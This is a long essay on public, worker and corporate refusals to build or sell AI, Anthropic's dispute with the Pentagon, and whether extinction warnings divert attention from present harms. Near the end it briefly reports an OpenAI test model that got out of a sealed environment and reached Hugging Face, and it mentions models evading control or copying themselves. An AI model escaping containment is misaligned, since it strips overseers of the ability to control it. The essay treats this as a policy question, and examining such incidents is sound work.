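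Little research has examined what the wider public thinks about not building an AI system. In 2024, Jimin Mun and colleagues asked 295 people to imagine uses of AI and describe the effects of developing them and of leaving them undeveloped. According to Chappidi and Singh, the participants wanted to avoid technosolutionism, the habit of treating every social problem as fixable by technology, but also feared losing benefits. What participants expected to happen if a system was not built helped predict whether they thought it should be built.

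That seems sensible, and it suggests that a survey asking only about a system's risks will misrepresent public opinion. Still, people were reacting to imagined tools, and liking the idea of AI care for the elderly doesn't mean agreeing to a particular company's camera in your mother's bedroom.

### Workers who say no

Employees have more leverage than the public because the company needs them. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the Maven contract lapse and published a list of AI uses it would not pursue.

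Google's employees have had much less success in 2026, failing to end the company's agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified networks. In May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes trying to stop the deal from inside, including by lobbying the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Collins's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) reports that a Google director had resigned over the military contracts by June. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over current military contracts.

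Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation if they spoke, and that her contract in principle barred her for life from criticising Google. The Chinese news site Guancha, which reported the interviews, also published Google's reply that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that company policy forbids retaliation.

When a worker resigns in protest, the company loses a critic and can hire a replacement who doesn't object. Acting together works better, at least when workers can get the result in an enforceable contract. After a strike in 2023, American screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Google's employees in 2018 had only a published promise.

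### Companies that limit what they sell

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software. Microsoft said it did not sell facial recognition to American police and would not until a national law governed the technology. In 2022 Microsoft also began to withdraw tools that inferred people's emotions, age or gender from their faces, partly because experts disagree about how to define emotion. The company kept some of this analysis for an app that describes the world to blind people.

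IBM's promise was narrower than many people had assumed. In 2023 it agreed a contract worth about £55 million to supply the British Home Office with a biometric system that included face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its position because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance.

Google's 2018 list ruled out weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Google removed the list in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition over AI and said democracies should lead AI development. The company still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

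Google's 2026 Pentagon contract shows how much the new wording permits. According to Guancha, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The contract therefore appears to allow both uses with such oversight, whereas the old list excluded weapons altogether. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, said that Google seems unable to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI and seems to know little about that use. A supplier that can't see how its models are used on a classified network will struggle to enforce even a strict limit.

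### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States, although the Pentagon wanted it to remove both limits. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, and that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

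Anthropic gives different reasons for the two limits. It says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that better models could remove. It opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which does not depend on how accurate the models are.

The Pentagon used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one supply chain risk designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the measure "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon can still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon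 can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so.

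Anthropic argues that if the ruling stands, American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A company can often afford to refuse when it would lose only the disputed contract, but it will be much more reluctant if it might lose its other government business too.

Another serious argument against supplier limits, besides the danger of a model failing at a bad moment, is that voters can remove a government that misuses surveillance but can't remove a company's executives. If suppliers decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, private firms are making part of a country's defence policy. Defenders of the limits usually reply that any seller may decline a sale, and that the Pentagon has eight other companies to buy from. That reply gets weaker if all the capable suppliers adopt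 the same limits.

### Are company refusals worth much?

Critics say that a company can withdraw a promise whenever it becomes expensive, and that nobody outside the company has a say. Google's list supports them, since it lasted less than seven years and the company needed no vote or hearing to drop it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers by secretly breaking a public promise, but can't force a company to keep a policy it openly abandons.

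Defenders reply that companies act sooner than the law. Microsoft pledged in 2020 not to sell facial recognition to American police, and Congress still hasn't passed a national law on police use of it. Google ruled out weapons in 2018, but the experts in Geneva won't recommend until 2028 whether a text on autonomous weapons should be binding. A limit that lasts seven years can prevent a good deal of harm, even if the company then drops it.

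But law is sometimes faster than companies. San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition a year before IBM and Microsoft acted, and other cities passed bans before their police were known to have used it. Johnson and colleagues found that passing an explicit ban takes far less time than getting a court to apply older laws to an algorithm. Companies' speed advantage is mainly over national legislatures and treaty negotiations.

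Speed also does little good if the customer can go elsewhere, as American police could to Clearview AI and the Pentagon to Anthropic's rivals.

On balance, company limits are worth having while there is no law, but they are a poor reason to delay making one. They would be more useful if companies wrote them into contracts, let an outsider check compliance, and gave public notice before changing them. Microsoft's 2020 pledge also usefully named the national law that would end it, so everyone can see whether that condition has been met, although a company can still break such a promise.

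## Do warnings of catastrophe divert attention from these decisions?

Some of the executives who decide what AI companies sell also warn that AI could kill everybody. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it. Critics replied that such warnings draw attention away from police cameras, welfare-benefit scores and other systems that already hurt people. If the critics are right, the warnings make it harder to stop a harmful system, whether or not they are true.

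### Where the diversion claim comes from

The worry that such warnings are a distraction predates ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. It spread in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months.

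The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of its authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They said the letter ignored exploited workers, stolen data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They also argued that treating software as a mind hides the responsibility of the people who built it. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters.

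Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (June 2023) also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who also co-wrote Stochastic Parrots, argued that companies' research reports misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination. According to netwars' *The AI Con* (2025), a review of their book, they see people who fear superintelligence and people who promise it as two sides of the same coin.

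The argument revived in September 2026, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within ten years, in a post that got 37 million views. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) replied that people should worry about fraud, child abuse images and deepfakes instead. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) made much the same case.

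These critics make at least four claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- The warnings make the public less concerned about present harms.
- They take up money and lawmakers' time that would otherwise go to present harms.
- They help AI companies by advertising how powerful the products are and letting the companies shape the rules.
- They lead to laws that miss the systems already in use.

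### Do people worry less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group in each experiment saw no headlines. Each of the other groups read five headlines with short opening texts, about either catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

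Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from those of people who read nothing. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

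| What people rated | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause catastrophe (1–5) | February | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI could cause present harms (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
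| | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about catastrophe made people more likely to think AI could cause one. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, and in February it raised one measure of that concern. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

The best evidence for diversion is the 0.42-point drop in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the figures were compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely.

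The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. This is a fair summary for individual opinions, but the experiments can't show the effect of years of such headlines, because participants read five and answered immediately. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, while a committee with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

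A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose. In October 2025, it tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did badly, and those about extinction came last. Extinction ranked fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, but last or second to last in most other groups.

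Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these 18 messages is unlikely to be due to chance. But only three messages described extinction, which is a small sample of the ways to describe it, and wording made a big difference. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score for the mental health theme. The test also measured which messages appeal to people, not whether hearing one makes another less persuasive.

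Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the warnings of 2023 and became noticeable only in August 2025, after news of teenage suicides involving chatbots. Warnings that most people ignored probably did not distract them from other concerns. But both studies predate the 2026 warnings, which reached far more people.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build public demand for rules on AI generally. So some people who fear a catastrophe now have a practical reason to draw attention to present harms.

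### Do the warnings take money and lawmakers' time?

Lawmakers' time is limited, but the share they give to AI can grow. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms, until warnings of extinction take up a quarter of its AI time. If the total stays at 100 hours, present harms get 75. If the warnings also make AI a bigger issue and the total rises to 160 hours, present harms get 120. In general, if extinction takes a share *s* of the time, present harms get less time than before only if the new total is less than 1 / (1 − *s*) times the old one.

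In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), Bender recalls that one of the US Senate's nine AI Insight Forums was entirely about extinction. At that share, other AI subjects lost no time if warnings of extinction led the Senate to spend at least 12.5 per cent more time on AI overall.

Warnings of catastrophe probably brought some attention to present harms at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, even though three of its four discussions of risk covered catastrophic dangers and only one covered democracy and rights. The government called the summit mainly because of the catastrophic dangers, and probably would not have held it otherwise.

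*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on indicators that Grunewald collected in 2023. One was Google searches for 14 topics, people and organisations associated with present harms or with weapons. When searches about extinction rose, searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League also rose, searches for copyright and AI ethics fell, and the other ten showed no clear change. This is weak evidence either way, because a news event could affect several of these searches at once, and most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI.

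Funding for work on present harms increased after the extinction statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to approve grants, so some of these decisions may have begun before the warnings.

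People concerned with extinction may still have raised more money. Marcus (2026) guesses in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that they have received close to a billion dollars in total. That money was diverted only if the donors would otherwise have funded work on present harms, which seems doubtful for donors who care mostly about extinction.

The money can buy influence even if nobody diverted it. Nathalie Maréchal, the guest on the podcast, says that effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI catastrophe, are spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. A congressional office whose AI adviser came through such a fellowship might well give catastrophe more attention than police cameras. This seems the most plausible way that attention gets diverted, but nobody has measured it.

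The strongest evidence against large-scale diversion is the laws that passed while the warnings were at their most prominent.

| Law | When | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's therapy law | August 2025 | AI acting as a therapist |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Catastrophic risks from the largest models |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Catastrophic risks from the largest models |
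| EU ban on nudification systems | July 2026 | Fake intimate images |
| California's SB 1119 | September 2026 | Children's use of companion chatbots |
| New York's chatbot law | October 2026 | Children's use of companion chatbots |

Governors Gavin Newsom and Kathy Hochul each signed both kinds of law. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Newsom signed SB 1119 in the same week as Hubinger's post, but legislators had written the bill months earlier. The effect of the latest warnings on new bills will therefore take longer to appear.

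A list of laws can't show what else legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. But some of the main gaps in the law are older than the warnings. In 2021, two years before the extinction statement, Congress failed to pass a moratorium on federal facial recognition, so something else must have stopped it.

Senator Bernie Sanders is the critics' best example of a politician who changed focus. Bender and Hanna complain that Sanders, long an advocate for workers, hosted a panel on AI's existential threat in April 2026 and treated labour and data centres as asides. But he was apparently working on both existential risk and labour, since Maréchal had recently attended a Sanders press conference with nurses, teachers and car workers and thought it dealt well with the threat to labour.

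Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the case against predictive optimization, used to argue that warnings of catastrophe divert attention from these decisions, but has since said he was wrong. He thinks the two groups of campaigners have often benefited from each other's policy work, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Warnings that AI might end civilisation make it sound powerful, which appeals to investors. Marcus writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever somebody warns that AI will kill everyone. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that both hopes and fears about AI help sustain its image as a supremely capable technology.

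Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made people both more eager to invest and more afraid. Investors could see that millions of people were already using the product, so they hardly needed a warning of extinction to interest them. The warnings might have increased investment further, but nobody has shown by how much.

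Warning of extinction is also a risky way for a company to advertise, because it gives lawmakers a reason to restrict the company and the public a reason to dislike it. People who ask whether a system should be built can quote the company's own warnings as a reason not to build it, which is the argument in the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

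The critics seem more persuasive about responsibility. In 2026 an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment got out and accessed the data platform Hugging Face. Ball complains that reporters said the model had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. A story about a rogue machine leads people to ask what the machine will do next instead of why the company's security was so poor and who should pay.

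Some critics doubt that the executives believe their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. The leaders are being inconsistent, but that doesn't prove they are insincere. An executive may expect the danger to come from later models, or may believe that rivals will build them anyway and that it is better to be among the builders. The second reason is a weak excuse, but people can sincerely believe it. Ball and Marcus both think Coxon and Hubinger meant what they wrote.

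A warning can be true even when it benefits the person giving it. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from people's fear of fire, but house fires are still a real danger. Finding out whether AI could cause a catastrophe requires examining what the systems can do and how well people can control them.

Motives do matter when readers can't check a claim and have to take the speaker's word for it. Ball, for example, asks how Hubinger arrived at a figure above 10 per cent and suspects that it has no basis. Readers have the same reason to consider the motives of people who play down the danger. Nick Clegg called for attention to present problems over speculative ones while he was head of global affairs at Meta, which was also building advanced models.

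Nature's complaint about who dominates the discussion doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the journal that the industry, through its letters, in effect decides who counts as an expert. An AI engineer may know how a model could escape its controls but knows less than a benefit claimant about what it is like to appeal against a secret score.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives have long had too much influence over the regulation of their industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. That suggests AI executives' influence comes from money and power, and that they would keep it even if they stopped talking about extinction. Lawmakers could reduce that influence by inviting more tenants, claimants and care workers to give evidence.

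### Do laws about catastrophe miss the systems in use?

The claim about laws is largely true, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act show. Both concern "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few companies can afford. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

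California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

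The table applies these definitions to some disputed systems, ignoring which country each is in.

| System | Frontier model? | Is the disputed harm "catastrophic"? |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI, the Dutch fraud score | No | No |
| COMPAS, the bail tool | No | No |
| Live facial recognition | No | No |
| The Harpy drone | No | No |
| ChatGPT, in conversations about suicide | Yes | No |
| Grok, when it undresses people in photographs | Probably | No |

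Most of the disputed systems don't meet the laws' definition of a frontier model, because a fraud score or a face matcher needs very little computing power. Even when a model is covered, the harm it causes usually falls below the laws' threshold for a disaster, because most harm from present systems affects people one at a time. Michigan's false fraud accusations, for example, were thousands of separate errors rather than one incident with 50 casualties.

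The laws also regulate the wrong organisations for this purpose. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class. The Act therefore leaves out the police forces, welfare agencies and hospitals that decide whom to scan, investigate or treat. A frontier developer could comply fully while a customer used its model to reject benefit claims without allowing an appeal.

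A law can omit these systems without diverting attention from them. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and bills concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, so the RAISE Act is unusual in its subject. ZwillGen (2025) likewise describes states working on frontier models, companion chatbots and automated decisions at the same time.

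The danger is that a legislature would pass a law on frontier models and assume it had dealt with AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom avoided this in 2024 by vetoing a bill on catastrophic risks, partly because its focus on large models overlooked smaller ones that might be equally harmful. A national law could do more damage if it regulated only the largest models but overrode state rules on bail tools or chatbots. People concerned about particular systems should check which state rules such a bill would override as well as which systems it would cover.

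### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues turned the claim that warnings of catastrophe divert attention into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. If both premises are true, then talk of existential risk does distract from present harms.

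For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find little evidence that companies mostly talk about the future. They cite Google's apology for a present fault, the biased and inaccurate pictures its Gemini model produced, and a complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company that wanted to use talk of catastrophe as a distraction would have little reason to silence employees who warned of it.

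Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the diversion claim is "largely unsupported", but concede that there may be some distraction and some real tradeoffs. For example, money spent on cleaning up training data to reduce biased decisions might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Their reconstruction makes the claim easier to reject than it needs to be, because its premise requires all four effects. A critic could drop three and still argue that executives have too much say. Some of the evidence is also weak, since one apology and one complaint can't establish how companies usually behave. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. His affiliation is relevant, but it doesn't refute their argument, just as owning shares in an AI company doesn't refute an executive's warning.

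In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) objects to Nature's editorial on different grounds. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people may ignore it, so anyone who wants to set aside concerns about extinction needs very strong evidence that those concerns are mistaken. Price thinks Nature's editors did not have such evidence and attacked the scientists' motives instead.

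The arithmetic partly supports Price. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, which is enough to justify some research. At Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent, it means 800 million, which would make extinction risk the most urgent problem in the world. But we can't tell from this calculation which probability is right or whether a given policy would lower it. Nor does the calculation justify neglecting harms that are certain and that a city council could stop next month. Price accepts this and wants regulators to deal with both the risk of extinction and these certain harms.

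Much of the disagreement about diversion is about the probability of extinction. People who call something a distraction assume that it matters less than what it distracts from. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent will think it gets too little attention, while someone who puts it at zero will think any attention is wasted. Counting laws and grants won't settle this disagreement, but it can show whether work on present harms has shrunk.

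### Do present harms distract from catastrophe?

Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of it, has said that modern issues too small to kill everyone derailed work to prevent catastrophe. Others say that American officials now associate the word "safety" with rules about bias and speech, so they stop listening when somebody raises extinction.

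The evidence for this reverse claim is no better than the evidence for the original. The White House told NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its AI guidance, which shows that some officials are hostile to work on present harms, but not that work on catastrophe suffered as a result. California and New York passed their frontier laws while they were also working on chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion covers only the effect of extinction warnings on concern for present harms, and the effect in the other direction could differ.

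A more interesting version of the reverse charge compares remedies. Halting development of stronger AI would prevent biased or manipulative superintelligent systems as well as lethal ones, whereas correcting a model's bias does nothing to stop it from escaping control. On this view, people who care about present harms should support a halt, while a rule about bias offers little to those who fear extinction.

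A halt to training larger models would not remove the systems already in use. If every company had stopped in 2023, American courts would still be using COMPAS and British police would still be scanning faces in crowds, because neither depends on larger models. A halt might limit future harms of the same kind, but ending the harms people suffer now requires decisions about particular uses.

### Attempts to join the two concerns

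Several writers argue that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions until society collapses under a shock it could otherwise have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the social and political effects of existing AI may worsen other existential risks, even without superintelligence.

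If that is right, the two concerns partly overlap. A government that can identify every protester is harmful today and would be harder to remove if it later did something catastrophic. Restricting police face searches would then help with both problems.

The idea is easy to stretch too far, though, because some present harms have no plausible connection to the end of civilisation. A hospital tool that raises too many false alarms should be fixed because it wastes nurses' time and patients may suffer. Anyone who claims that a particular harm adds to existential risk needs to explain how, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* presents itself as only a first step towards such explanations. It is also somewhat distasteful to treat a family wrongly accused of fraud as important because its misfortune might contribute to extinction.

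Other writers argue that the same work can address both current and catastrophic risks. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (August 2023), Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Four AI researchers who doubt the extinction scenarios reach a similar conclusion in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They point out that a flawed AI system wired into nuclear weapons could kill millions without being superintelligent, and that work on such present concerns also reduces longer-term risks.

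The escape of OpenAI's test model is a case where people who disagree about extinction can still support the same remedies. Someone who fears superintelligence sees a model that got around its limits, while Mitchell sees a company with poor security. Both should want companies to contain test models properly, report failures, and pay for any damage.

Shared remedies work less well for systems such as bail scores than for frontier models. Outside audits, incident reporting requirements and whistleblower protections can help with both, but only if the law covers both. Audits and incident reports also do not determine whether a court should use a bail score at all.

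The Global Call for AI Red Lines comes closer to that decision. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Their examples include typical worries about catastrophe, such as systems that copy themselves without permission or help make weapons of mass destruction, but also mass surveillance, social scoring, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and chatbots that pass themselves off as people.

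These examples fit on one list because people can support a prohibition for different reasons. One person may oppose autonomous weapons to protect human dignity and another to prevent massacres, and both can support the same treaty. Their agreement will be harder to keep when governments write the exceptions, because the person worried about massacres may accept a weapon that attacks only tanks, which the person concerned with dignity may still reject.

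Governments are also far behind the timetable, since even the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons will last until 2028. But the European Union has already prohibited some social scoring, and New York has forbidden chatbots to tell minors that they are human. Both acted without a global agreement or a settled estimate of how likely extinction is.
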